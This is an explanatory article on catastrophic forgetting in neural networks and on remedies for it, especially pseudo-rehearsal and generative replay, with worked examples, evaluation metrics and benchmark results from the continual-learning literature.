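# Catastrophic forgetting and generative replay with episodic and semantic memories

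## Catastrophic forgetting and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting, called catastrophic interference in older papers, is the abrupt loss of performance on earlier tasks when an artificial neural network trains on new ones. It is the main obstacle to continual learning, which means learning from data that arrive in sequence, without free access to the earlier data. Generative replay is one method for reducing it. A trained generative model produces imitations of the old data, and the network trains on these together with the new data. Some systems also use two memories, named after types of human memory in psychology. A fast episodic memory holds recent or specific experiences, and a slow semantic memory holds general knowledge such as categories.

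A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit acts on the next. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the error on the current examples. In joint training, those examples are a shuffled mix from all tasks, so the steps reduce the error across all of them. When the examples come only from the newest task, nothing in the procedure preserves performance on the earlier ones. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) reports that engineers who receive new data tend to retrain the whole network from scratch on old and new data together. This is expensive, but training on the new data alone damages what the network has already learned, and even continuing to train the existing network on the mixture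 often gives unsatisfactory results.

Thrun's definition of lifelong learning, which Mundt, Hong and colleagues (2020) revisit in *A Wholistic View of Continual Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, did not require retention. Under this definition, a system that has performed N tasks uses the knowledge from them to help with the next one, which it could do while getting steadily worse at the first N. Chen and Liu later added maintaining accumulated knowledge as a goal. In *LibContinual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) make retention explicit by requiring that, after T tasks, the learner have a single set of weights with the lowest possible sum of expected errors over all T. While training on task t, however, the learner has little or no data from tasks 1 to t − 1, so it cannot compute most of the sum it is supposed to minimise.

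### How new training overwrites old knowledge

A model with two weights is enough to show the mechanism. Its output is y = w1·x1 + w2·x2. Both weights start at zero, and training reduces the squared error ½(y − target)². The gradient of this error is (y − target) multiplied by the input, so each step changes w1 in proportion to x1 and w2 in proportion to x2.

Task A has one example, with input (1,1) and target 2. Because the two inputs are equal, each step adds the same amount to both weights, and training ends with weights (1,1), where the output is 2. Task B also has one example, with input (1,0) and target 0. At weights (1,1), the output for B is 1, so training on B lowers w1 until it reaches zero. It leaves w2 unchanged because the second input is zero. With the weights now at (0,1), the output for B is correct, but the output for A has dropped from 2 to 1.

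The model had the capacity to learn both tasks. Weights of (0,2) give 2 on A and 0 on B, and gradient descent finds them if it alternates between the two examples in small steps. Training on B alone does not move the weights from (0,1) to (0,2), because both give the same output on B's example. Long blocks of training also work if they are repeated. A second round of A and then B ends at (0, 1.5), a third at (0, 1.75), and the error on A halves each time. The damage comes from training on B without ever returning to A. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same argument for deep networks. A network that forgets its first task under sequential training can learn both when the examples are interleaved, so limited capacity cannot explain the forgetting.

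In the same model, a gradient step on B changes the output for A by an amount proportional to B's error times the inner product of the two inputs, here 1·1 + 1·0 = 1. If B's input were (1,−1), the inner product would be zero and training on B would not change the output for A. In a network with several layers, the inputs to the last layer are the activity patterns of the hidden units, which usually overlap. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work, attributes forgetting to this sharing of a single set of weights. Sharing also lets a network generalise, because a change made for one example carries over to similar ones. It is hard to remove the harmful transfer while keeping the useful kind.

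### The first demonstrations

Researchers knew early on that new learning would disturb old learning, but they expected the effect to be mild. Hinton and colleagues supposed in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on earlier ones. McCloskey and Cohen tested this in 1989 with simple arithmetic, using a network with 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts (1+1 to 9+1, and 1+2 to 1+9) until it made no mistakes, and then trained only on the 17 "twos" facts. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one pass through the twos and to 30% after two. French reports the later decline, to 20% within five trials, 1% after five more, and 0% by the fifteenth.

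The way the digits were coded probably made the forgetting worse. Three neighbouring input units represented each digit, and consecutive digits shared two of the three, so the inputs for 1+3 and 2+3 shared five of their six active digit units. In terms of the two-weight model, these inputs had a large inner product but different targets.

McCloskey and Cohen then compared a network with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, subjects learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list gradually. At the point in second-list training where people still recalled about half of the first list, the network recalled almost none of it. McCloskey and Cohen changed the number of hidden units and the learning rate, overtrained the network on the first list and froze some of its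 connections, but none of these changes reduced the interference to an acceptable level.

Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same problem in recognition tasks, where people study items one after another and then judge whether a test item was among them. Ratcliff modelled this with multilayer networks that learned to reproduce each studied item at their outputs. The networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. Even one learning trial on new material caused a marked loss, and extra hidden units did not help. Items learned in groups were retained better than items learned singly, though the loss was still large. Ratcliff also found, as the arithmetic experiments could not have, that the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones either declined or rose and then fell as learning went on, whereas in people it improves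 with study.

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment with two sets of 16 problems, the "ones" and the "twos", that had no problem in common. The original result held up: the average number of correct answers on the ones fell from 16 to 8.6 after one pass through the twos and to 2.8 after five. To see how complete the loss was, they then retrained the network on the ones, mixed with a new set of "threes". Accuracy on the ones rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five, which they took as a sign that much of the old knowledge had survived in the weights. But the network did about equally well on the new threes over the same five passes, which weakens that evidence. A reliable advantage for the ones appeared only over the first 25 passes, so some of the old knowledge had survived, but perhaps not very much. French notes that later work found forgetting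 that quick retraining does not undo.

Their broader objection concerned the training schedule. Children do not master the ones and then never see them again, and a little retraining along the way would have prevented most of the collapse. This is true, and the two-weight model behaves the same way when its blocks recur. The objection matters to psychologists who want a realistic model of childhood, but retraining is not an option for a continual learner that can no longer obtain its old data.

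Animals may also forget catastrophically. French describes experiments in which rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 again. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than if they had never learned it. Rats that had learned both intervals in the same period could later switch between them quickly. French considers complete overwriting one reasonable interpretation of the data, and a simple network would show the same effect of training order.

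### Stability, plasticity and the main remedies

A learner needs both plasticity, the ability to learn new things, and stability, the ability to retain what it has learned. Large weight changes help a network learn new things but risk overwriting what it already knows. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting but also prevents learning. This tradeoff is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, and each remedy for forgetting handles it differently.

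Some methods reduce forgetting by penalizing changes to weights that mattered to earlier tasks. *Measuring Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Kemker, McClure and colleagues, 2017) gives the penalty in elastic weight consolidation (EWC) as ½λ Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)², where wᵢ* is the value of a weight after the old task and λ sets the overall strength. Fᵢ, taken from the Fisher information, estimates how much the old task depends on that weight. Synaptic intelligence (SI) uses the same kind of penalty but estimates each weight's importance during training, from the path the weights take.

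In the two-weight model, both weights have the same importance after task A, which equals 1 under the standard assumption of normally distributed errors with unit variance. Training on B with the EWC penalty then minimises ½w1² + ½λ[(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²]. The minimum is at w1 = λ/(1 + λ) and w2 = 1. The output for A is then too low by 1/(1 + λ), and the output for B is too high by λ/(1 + λ). These two errors add up to 1 for any λ, so a stronger penalty only moves error from the old task to the new one.

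Yet (0,2) solves both tasks. Training with the EWC penalty misses it because EWC uses only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which treats each weight separately and does not account for a rise in w2 making up for a fall in w1. The full matrix includes this dependence. With it, the penalty becomes ½λ(w1 + w2 − 2)², and training on B reaches (0,2). So at least in this small case, the trade-off comes from the diagonal penalty rather than the tasks. The full matrix is impractical for large networks, but van de Ven and colleagues mention approximations that retain part of what the diagonal leaves out.

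Gradient projection, which Li and colleagues class as an optimisation-based method, removes the part of each update that would disturb old tasks. In the example, it would move the weights along the line w1 + w2 = 2, again to (0,2). Another method adds a new sub-network for each task and leaves the old ones unchanged. Memory use then rises with the number of tasks, and Kemker and colleagues point out that the new sub-network cannot reuse what the old ones have learned. Replay mixes the new data with examples that represent the old data. These can be stored real examples or, in pseudo-rehearsal, artificial inputs that the old network has labelled.

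Deep networks can lose plasticity as well as forget. After a long sequence of tasks, they may become markedly slower to learn anything new, as Dohare and colleagues found (cited by van de Ven and colleagues). A network that forgets less is therefore not necessarily a good continual learner, and evaluations have to measure both forgetting and loss of plasticity.

### Average accuracy and backward transfer

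The results of most experiments can be summarized in a table of accuracies. Let a(i, j) be the network's accuracy on the test examples of task j after it finishes training on task i. The following invented figures are for a network that learns three tasks in turn.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 98% | – | – |
| After training on task 2 | 71% | 97% | – |
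| After training on task 3 | 52% | 80% | 96% |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row:

average accuracy = [a(T,1) + a(T,2) + … + a(T,T)] / T

For this table it is (52 + 80 + 96)/3 = 76%. Backward transfer is the mean change in accuracy on each earlier task since the network learned it:

backward transfer = {[a(T,1) − a(1,1)] + … + [a(T,T−1) − a(T−1,T−1)]} / (T − 1)

In this example, backward transfer is [(52 − 98) + (80 − 97)]/2 = −31.5 percentage points. A negative value means forgetting, while a positive value would mean that learning later tasks had improved performance on earlier ones, which neural networks rarely achieve.

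Neither average accuracy nor backward transfer is sufficient by itself. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of two networks that each learn two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, because it has overwritten everything; the other scores 100% and 0%, because it has stopped learning. Both have an average accuracy of 50%. Backward transfer is −100 points for the network that forgot and 0 for the one that stopped learning, so it distinguishes them but does not penalize the failure to learn. That failure does lower a third quantity, the mean accuracy on each task just after training on it, which is the mean of the table's diagonal. Average accuracy equals this mean plus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer, so two methods can have the same average accuracy even if one learns new tasks better and forgets more. In the table above, 97 − (2/3) × 31.5 = 76.

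Terms vary between papers. Li and colleagues call the mean of the final row "last accuracy". To calculate what they call "average accuracy", they take the mean over the tasks seen so far after each stage of training, then average those means. In the invented table, the stage means are 98%, 84% and 76%, so their "average accuracy" is 86%, ten points above the figure for the finished network. Below, average accuracy means accuracy over all tasks at the end of training.

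### Three test settings

The same network, trained on the same data in the same order, can appear to forget a little or nearly everything, depending on what it has to predict at test time. In *Three types of incremental learning*, Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022) sorted these prediction problems into three settings and ran the same methods in each. Their simplest benchmark was split MNIST, which divides the MNIST collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, for example 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

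In task-incremental learning, the network is told during testing which task an image belongs to. If the task is the pair 2 and 3, it only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, the network is not told the task, but the possible answers are the same for every task. With the pairs above, it has to decide whether a digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to choose among all the classes seen so far, which after the last task means all ten digits.

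The network in the experiment had two hidden layers of 400 units and trained for 2,000 steps on each task. The table gives average accuracy over 20 runs, with the digits paired at random in each run.

| Setting | No protection | EWC | SI | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.32% | 99.06% | 99.20% | 99.67% |
| Domain-incremental | 60.13% | 63.03% | 66.94% | 98.59% |
| Class-incremental | 19.89% | 20.64% | 21.20% | 98.17% |

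Suppose the unprotected network is perfect on the last pair of digits and has completely forgotten the other four pairs. In the domain-incremental setting, it would still guess right half the time on the forgotten pairs, for an average of (100 + 4 × 50)/5 = 60%. In the class-incremental setting, it would assign every image to one of the last two digits and score (100 + 4 × 0)/5 = 20%. Both values are within a fraction of a point of the measured ones. The task-incremental result of 84% corresponds to roughly 80% on the earlier pairs. Each task in that setting has its own output units, which later training does not change, so forgetting comes only from changes to the shared hidden layers.

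EWC and SI nearly match joint training when the network is told which task it is being tested on, but they barely help when it has to choose among all ten digits. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that this is because protecting old weights doesn't teach the network to distinguish classes from different tasks. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and then 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2, even if it keeps the earlier skill intact. Replay can teach these distinctions because it puts old and new classes into the same training step. It was the only strategy among the best performers in all three settings.

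High scores in the task-incremental setting deserve some suspicion for another reason. If the task is known at test time, one can train a separate small network for each task and forget nothing. In the same experiment, five such networks with the same total number of weights as the shared one reached 99.57%, better than either penalty method. A method meant to prevent forgetting in this setting should beat that figure. The class-incremental test is usually more informative.

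Digits are also an easy case. The same experiment split CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs, into ten tasks of ten classes. In the class-incremental setting, the unprotected network ended at 7.71% accuracy and EWC at 8.24%, compared with 49.78% for joint training. In 2017, Kemker and colleagues found, using bird photographs and sound recordings, that methods that did well on MNIST performed significantly worse on harder data, and that none of them solved the problem.

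Forgetting persists even though newer networks start from extensive pre-training and many recent methods freeze most of the pre-trained weights, which limits what later tasks can overwrite. Li and colleagues put 19 methods published between 2016 and 2025 into one software library, several of them built on large pre-trained image models, and tested them under stricter conditions than usual. The network saw each example only once, all methods had the same memory budget, or each task mixed unrelated classes from different datasets. Many of the representative methods lost significant accuracy. Some of that loss is not forgetting as measured by backward transfer, because a network that sees each example once also learns each task less well to begin with. But the single pass also worsens forgetting, because the network can lose what it learned from a task's early batches before it finishes that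 task.

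## Replaying samples that a network generates itself

Replay needs old examples, which a continual learner may no longer have. But it still has the old network, which produces an output for any input. Pseudo-rehearsal makes up inputs, labels them with the old network's outputs, and trains on these pairs in place of the missing examples.

### Random inputs and recorded outputs

Anthony Robins introduced the method in *Catastrophic forgetting, rehearsal and pseudorehearsal* (1995). Robins first repeated some of Ratcliff's experiments using real old items, including one in which the network rehearsed the most recently learned items along with each new one. Other schedules worked better, and the best was sweep rehearsal, in which the network trained on the new item and a new random selection of old items on every pass through the training set, and forgot little.

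Pseudo-rehearsal uses artificial items in place of the old ones. Before training on anything new, the experimenter feeds random input patterns, such as strings of zeros and ones, through the network and records the outputs. Training then mixes the new item with these input-output pairs, and the recorded outputs stay fixed as targets while the weights change. Robins found that this gave the network the advantages of rehearsal without access to the original items.

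According to Robins, the random pairs can protect old items, despite being meaningless, because they are samples of the function the network computes. Training on them keeps the function near its old values at the sampled points while the new item changes it elsewhere. Whether this protects the old items depends on where the sampled points lie.

In the two-weight model from the previous section, task A (input (1,1), target 2) left the weights at (1,1), and training on task B alone (input (1,0), target 0) moved them to (0,1). Suppose training on B also includes one made-up input, or probe, paired with the output the old weights gave for it. Whether the model still forgets task A depends entirely on the probe.

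| Probe | Old output | Weights after training on B and the probe | Output for A (should be 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |
| (2, 1) | 3 | (0, 3) | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

With the probe (0,1), the model keeps its old answer for the probe but forgets A exactly as much as it would have without replay. Replaying (1,1) with its old output, 2, prevents the model from forgetting A. For a probe (p, q) with q not zero, the output for A ends at 1 + p/q, which equals 2 only if p = q, that is, when the probe is a multiple of A's input. Replay can even make forgetting worse, as with the probe (1,−1), where the output for A drops to 0, further from the target than without replay.

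Using many random probes does not remove the problem. In this model, if the two coordinates of the probes are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the average error over a large number of probes is ½[(w1 − 1)² + (w2 − 1)²]. This is the EWC penalty from the previous section, which misses the solution at (0,2). Replaying A's own input gives ½(w1 + w2 − 2)², the penalty from the full Fisher matrix, which reaches that solution.

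Two inputs are very few, however, and random probes work better when a network has more inputs. In *Catastrophic forgetting in simple networks*, Frean and Robins (1999) showed that pseudo-rehearsal in a linear network may not work when the network has few inputs but, under fairly mild assumptions, must work when it has many.

A rough calculation with random strings of n zeros and ones suggests why. Each string contains about n/2 ones, and two strings share a one in about n/4 places. So if plain gradient descent corrects a linear network's output for one string, about half of the correction carries over to the other. Most of this overlap comes from the strings' average (½, ½, …, ½), which is a component they all share. The random probes also contain this component, so training on many of them prevents changes along it. Typically, around 1/√n of the correction still carries over, or a tenth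 for strings of length 100.

That calculation assumes that the old items are random strings, which images are not. Handwritten digits occupy a tiny part of the space of possible pixel patterns, and their overlap with one another has little to do with an average shared with noise. A network with hidden layers may also respond to noise quite differently from how it responds to digits, in which case keeping its outputs for noise fixed does little to preserve its outputs for digits.

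### Random inputs fail on images

*Deep Generative Dual Memory Network for Continual Learning* (Kamra, Gupta and Liu, 2018) tested random-input replay on images as a baseline for a system with two memories. One test sequence had ten tasks, each a single MNIST digit. The network had two hidden layers of 24 units. The baseline could use up to 18,000 examples at a time, and random images labelled by the network itself filled the space left over after the current digit's examples.

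At the end of the sequence of digits, the random-input baseline had an average accuracy of 10%, the same as EWC and the network with no protection. Replay from a trained generative model reached 59.6%. The baseline also scored close to the unprotected network on other data. Both scored 16.7% on six geometric shapes. The baseline scored 13.4% on eight Hindi consonants and 57.4% on six altered versions of MNIST, compared with 12.5% and 58.8% for the unprotected network.

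Single-digit tasks are unusually hard to retain. Every example in a task has the same label, so the network can solve the task without using the image, by raising the bias of one output unit, a constant added to that unit's score for every input. This immediately ruins the network's performance on all the earlier tasks.

On the digits, the random-input replay baseline forgot less than the unprotected network because it had learned less. Its backward transfer was −44.4 points, against −77.8 for the unprotected network. The formula that links backward transfer to average accuracy gives a mean accuracy just after training of 10 + 0.9 × 44.4 = 50% for the baseline and 80% for the unprotected network. Kamra and colleagues report that the baseline network often developed an output bias too large to recover from, and that the replay kept it in that state.

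This result alone may not settle whether random inputs can protect memories of images, because it could have been a training failure in a very small network. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017) got the same result with larger networks and different tasks. In *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, they replayed random Gaussian noise paired with the old network's responses, and it did not reduce forgetting on MNIST images. They note that noise had been enough in earlier work on tasks as simple as pairing binary patterns.

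Replaying inputs that only partly resemble the old data can still reduce forgetting. A method called learning without forgetting replays the images of the current task, labelled by the old network. On split MNIST, this means training on images of 2 and 3 to retain the ability to classify 0 and 1. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, measured its average accuracy at 71.50% in the domain-incremental setting, against 59.21% without protection. In the class-incremental setting, its accuracy was only 23.85%, against 19.90% without protection.

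They also tried the method on permuted MNIST, in which every task contains all ten digits but rearranges the pixels in its own fixed random order, so the images of one task look nothing like those of another. In the task-incremental setting, the method did worse than no protection, scoring 69.84% against 81.79%. The probe (1,−1) was similarly harmful in the two-weight model.

### Training a generator alongside the solver

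Generative replay trains a second model to produce inputs for replay that resemble the old data. Mocanu and colleagues proposed a version in 2016 that used restricted Boltzmann machines, an older kind of generative model. A year later, Shin and colleagues developed the method for deep networks and called it deep generative replay. Their system pairs a generator, which produces inputs, with a solver, which performs the task.

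1. Train the generator and the solver on the first task. Keep a copy of both and discard the data.
2. When the next task arrives, draw inputs from the old generator and label each with the old solver.
3. Train the generator on a mixture of new real inputs and generated old ones, so that it covers all the tasks so far.
4. Train the solver on the same mixture, using true labels for the real inputs and the old solver's labels for the generated ones.
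5. Replace the old copies with the newly trained pair, discard the data, and return to step 2 when another task arrives.

This procedure differs from pseudo-rehearsal only in the inputs used in step 2. Step 3 is essential because the generator is also a neural network and would otherwise forget the first task while learning the second. Training the generator on its own samples protects against this forgetting, but defects in the samples can build up from task to task.

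Knowledge passes from the old pair to the new one only through labelled samples, so the new networks need not have the same structure as the old ones. EWC requires the same structure because its penalty refers to individual weights. The drawback of replay is the extra model, which takes memory and training time. The old copies must also be kept while the new pair trains, unless all the replay samples are generated in advance.

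### Two kinds of generator

The generator has to turn random numbers into plausible new inputs. Two kinds of neural network that do this were in wide use by 2017, and most early work on generative replay used one of them.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converts an image x into a short code z and the decoder turns the code back into an image. For each number in the code, the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Training draws the number as z = μ + σ·ε, where ε is fresh noise from a standard normal distribution, and then adjusts both networks to reduce a loss with two parts:

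VAE loss = reconstruction error + ½ Σ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − log σⱼ²)

The first part measures how far the decoded image is from the original, pixel by pixel. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the probability distribution of codes for x differs from a standard normal distribution. It is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1.

The second part makes the model usable for replay by keeping the codes for the training images close to the standard normal distribution. Without it, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a code drawn at random would probably fall in a gap between them and decode to nonsense. To create a new image, one draws z from the standard normal distribution and runs only the decoder. The results tend to be blurry because, where the code leaves a pixel's value uncertain, the decoder reduces its expected error by outputting an intermediate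 grey.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has no encoder and does not reconstruct images. Its generator G turns random noise z into an image, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that an image is real. The two train against each other on a single quantity:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image and E is the average over the data or the noise. Training the discriminator raises V by pushing D towards 1 for real images and towards 0 for generated ones. Training the generator lowers V by making it produce images that the discriminator rates as real. If the generated images have exactly the same distribution as the real ones, the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for every image.

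GAN samples are usually sharper than VAE samples, but a GAN may leave out part of the data. A generator that produces convincing sevens but no fours can still do well against its discriminator. This is a serious fault for replay because the solver would not be retrained on fours. Shin and colleagues used WGAN-GP, a variant designed for more stable training. Its discriminator outputs a score instead of a probability, and a penalty limits how steeply that score can change.

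A basic VAE or GAN generates samples without class labels, so generative replay needs the old solver to label them.

### The solver's loss and its labels

Let S(x; θᵢ) be the solver's output for input x when its weights are θᵢ, where i is the number of the current task. Let Dᵢ be the data of task i, Gᵢ₋₁ the old generator, and L the error on a single example. The solver trains on

loss(θᵢ) = r · E over (x, y) from Dᵢ of L(S(x; θᵢ), y) + (1 − r) · E over x′ from Gᵢ₋₁ of L(S(x′; θᵢ), S(x′; θᵢ₋₁))

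The first term is the average error on the new data. The second is the average disagreement between the new solver and the old one on generated inputs. The old weights θᵢ₋₁ stay fixed, so only changes to θᵢ affect the second term.

The mixing weight r, between 0 and 1, sets how much the new task counts relative to all the old ones. Shin and colleagues leave it to be chosen according to how important the new task is. Van de Ven and Tolias set it to one divided by the number of tasks so far. On the fifth task, the new data has a weight of 0.2 and the replayed data 0.8, which gives each of the five tasks an equal share. The weights apply to averages, so they do not determine how many samples to use. In these experiments, every training step used 128 new and 128 replayed images, so the computation per step did not grow with the number of tasks.

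The old solver can label a generated image in two ways. A hard label is the class it gives the highest probability, and Shin and colleagues used hard labels in their classification experiments. Soft targets are its probabilities for all the classes. Suppose a generated digit is a blur between a 4 and a 9, and the old solver's raw scores are 3 for "4", 2 for "9" and 0 for "1". The hard label is "4". The soft targets, calculated by exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the total, are 0.71 for "4", 0.26 for "9" and 0.04 for "1". They preserve the information that the image also looks like a 9 and hardly at all like a 1.

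One usually softens the targets further by dividing the scores by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities. With T = 2, the value that van de Ven and Tolias used, the three probabilities become 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. The new solver's scores are also divided by T during training, and the loss on a replayed image is −T² Σ ỹ_c log p_c, where ỹ_c is the target for class c and p_c is the new solver's probability. Dividing by T makes the gradients smaller, and the factor T² compensates, so the replayed images carry about as much weight as they would with hard labels.

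In the class-incremental setting, the old solver can give probabilities only for the classes it has learned, so the new task's classes receive a target of zero on every replayed image. From these targets, the new solver learns that a generated image of the digit 0 is not a 2, which it could not learn by comparing images within either task's own data.

### When generative replay equals joint training

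Shin and colleagues claim that generative replay is equivalent to joint training if the generator is perfect.

Joint training on i tasks with equal weight minimises the average error across all of them. One can split that average into the error on task i, with weight 1/i, and the error on the pooled data of the earlier tasks, with weight 1 − 1/i. Now set r = 1/i in the loss for generative replay. The first terms are identical. The second terms are also identical under two conditions:

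- the generated inputs have the same distribution as the pooled inputs of the earlier tasks, with each task in its proper share;
- the old solver gives the correct label for each of them.

The two losses and their gradients are then equal for every setting of the network's weights. Training on a perfect imitation of the old data is therefore equivalent to training on the data itself. This also holds for other values of r, except that the equivalent joint training gives the new task a weight of r instead of an equal share.

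The two-weight model is a special case. A generator that always produces (1,1), with an old solver that answers 2, gives the loss ½r·w1² + ½(1 − r)(w1 + w2 − 2)². For any r strictly between 0 and 1, the minimum is at (0,2), which solves both tasks perfectly, so the mixing weight r affects only the speed of training. It affects the final result when the solver cannot satisfy all the tasks at once, or when the replayed data is flawed.

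Hard labels can violate the second condition even if the old solver is as good as any solver could be. People who label a sloppy digit might call it a 4 seven times out of ten and a 9 the other three. A hard label makes it a 4 every time, so the replay loss differs from the joint loss. Soft targets at T = 1 avoid this difference if the old solver outputs the true probability P(c|x) of each class c. The usual classification loss is −log p_y, and its average over the true labels of an image is −Σ P(c|x) log p_c, which is then exactly the loss on the soft targets. The old solver can therefore satisfy the condition even though it cannot predict every label.

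Real solvers also make mistakes, and the new solver learns these mistakes through replay. For this reason, Shin and colleagues used what they called exact replay, rather than joint training, as their upper bound. Exact replay pairs real old inputs with the old solver's labels, so any gap between it and generative replay comes from the generator alone.

### Shin and colleagues' experiments

Shin and colleagues first tested how well a solver can learn from generated data alone. They trained a generator and a solver on the real MNIST images, then trained a new pair from scratch on samples from the first pair, a third pair on samples from the second, and so on. The five solvers' accuracies on the real test images were 98.81%, 98.64%, 98.58%, 98.53% and 98.56%.

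Over four rounds of copying, the number of errors on 10,000 test images rose from 119 to 144, so accuracy fell by only a quarter of a percentage point. Shin and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge passed down the chain without loss is therefore slightly too strong. The chain included no new tasks, so the result is evidence for the quality of the copies but not yet for continual learning.

They then trained one solver on a sequence of permuted MNIST tasks. With generative replay, it kept nearly its full accuracy on every earlier task. Without replay, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped, and replaying noise instead did not help.

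A third experiment used two sets of digit images, MNIST and the Street View House Numbers (SVHN), which are colour photographs of numbers on buildings. The solver trained on one set and then the other, in both orders. With generative replay, it performed as well on the first set as with exact replay. Without replay, its accuracy on the first set fell sharply, though not to zero, because digits look somewhat alike in both sets. The solver without replay did slightly better on the second set, because at that stage it trained only on that set.

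Shin and colleagues also used the same two datasets to test generated images inside another method, learning without forgetting. They trained a network with this method on SVHN and then on MNIST, with a separate output layer for each. Its accuracy on SVHN fell once training began to change the shared layers. When generated house numbers replaced the MNIST images in the replay, the network kept most of what it had learned.

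The hardest test was split MNIST in the class-incremental setting. The unprotected solver forgot every earlier pair of digits. Replaying noise with the old solver's responses also failed, although training still included the labels of old classes. Generative replay performed almost as well as exact replay. After each task, the generator's samples included all the digits so far in roughly equal numbers, as the argument for equivalence requires. But Shin and colleagues saw some loss of performance when they ran the same five-task test on SVHN, whose house numbers are harder to imitate than MNIST digits. They attribute the loss to the generator.

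The paper presents these results as curves, except for the chain of solvers. Van de Ven and Tolias later reported numerical results for the method using their own implementation, with a VAE in place of the GAN. The table gives average accuracy on five tasks of split MNIST and ten tasks of permuted MNIST. In the class-incremental version of permuted MNIST, the network has to identify both the digit and the permutation.

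| Method | Split, domain-incremental | Split, class-incremental | Permuted, domain-incremental | Permuted, class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 59.21% | 19.90% | 78.51% | 17.26% |
| EWC | 63.95% | 20.01% | 94.31% | 25.04% |
| Generative replay, hard labels | 95.72% | 90.79% | 95.09% | 92.19% |
| Generative replay, soft targets | 96.83% | 91.79% | 97.35% | 96.38% |
| Joint training | 98.42% | 97.94% | 97.59% | 97.59% |

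Generative replay performed well in all four columns. On permuted MNIST in the domain-incremental setting, though, EWC came within a point of generative replay with hard labels, so success on that benchmark is weak evidence for replay in particular. In the class-incremental columns, the methods differed by around 70 points. Soft targets helped everywhere, by one point on split MNIST in the class-incremental setting and by four on permuted MNIST.

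Even with soft targets, generative replay scored six points below joint training in the class-incremental setting of split MNIST, whose images are among the easiest in machine learning. By the argument above, the shortfall must come from imperfect samples, imperfect labels or incomplete training.

### How much replay is enough

Generative replay seems wasteful because it retrains on every earlier task, and training a good generator may be as hard as the original problem. In *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020) tested both concerns on split MNIST. They used a solver with two hidden layers of 400 units and a VAE of similar size with a code of 100 numbers, and repeated each experiment 20 times.

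Van de Ven and Tolias first compared generative replay with the main alternatives, and it was the only method to learn all ten digits in the class-incremental setting. The weight penalties, EWC and SI, again worked only in the task-incremental setting. Poor tuning does not seem to explain this failure, because Van de Ven and Tolias had searched a much wider range of penalty strengths than usual and chosen values several orders of magnitude larger than typical ones. With these values, EWC scored 98.64% in the task-incremental setting but only 20.01% in the class-incremental one.

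There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. In *Continual Learning*, Lesort (2020) offers a proof that methods which only restrict changes to a network cannot learn to distinguish between data seen in separate learning episodes. Van de Ven and colleagues concluded more cautiously that some form of replay might be required.

Class-incremental learning can also work without replay. In their 2022 comparison of the three settings, van de Ven and colleagues included a classifier that trains a separate generative model for each class and assigns an image to the class whose model fits it best. Learning a new digit leaves the models of the old ones unchanged, so the classifier needs no replay. It compares old and new classes when it identifies an image, rather than during training as replay does. On class-incremental split MNIST, it reached 93.82% accuracy, compared with 90.35% for generative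 replay with hard labels.

To test the objection about waste, van de Ven and colleagues kept 128 new images in each training step but reduced the number of replayed images from 128. Even with one replayed image per step, generative replay was still competitive in the task-incremental setting and beat every method without replay in the class-incremental setting.

Even at the ratio of 1 to 128, the solver practised on 2,000 generated images per task, one at each training step. The loss also weighted the average over the replayed images by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of tasks so far, however many images there were. On the fifth task, the single replayed image therefore had a weight of 0.8, four times that of the 128 new images together. The experiment shows that replay can take little computation, because a noisy estimate of the old tasks' error is good enough, but it does not show that the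 old tasks can have a small share in the loss.

To test the objection about quality, van de Ven and colleagues shrank the VAE's hidden layers. With only 10 units per layer, the VAE produced visibly poor digits, yet the solver's accuracy fell only moderately. Poor images can work where random inputs fail because a poor image of a 3 still has strokes in roughly the right places, so it is far closer to a real 3 than noise is. Similarly, a probe in the two-weight model does not have to equal A's input exactly. The probe (1, 1.1) would leave the output for A at about 1.91, an error of 0.09 instead of 1.

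Van de Ven and colleagues suspected that so little replay sufficed because not forgetting something is much easier than learning it. To test this, they ran a control in which they reset the networks to random weights after generating the replay samples for a new task. The networks then had to learn all the earlier tasks again from the replay, and a few samples, or poor ones, were no longer enough to match the original performance.

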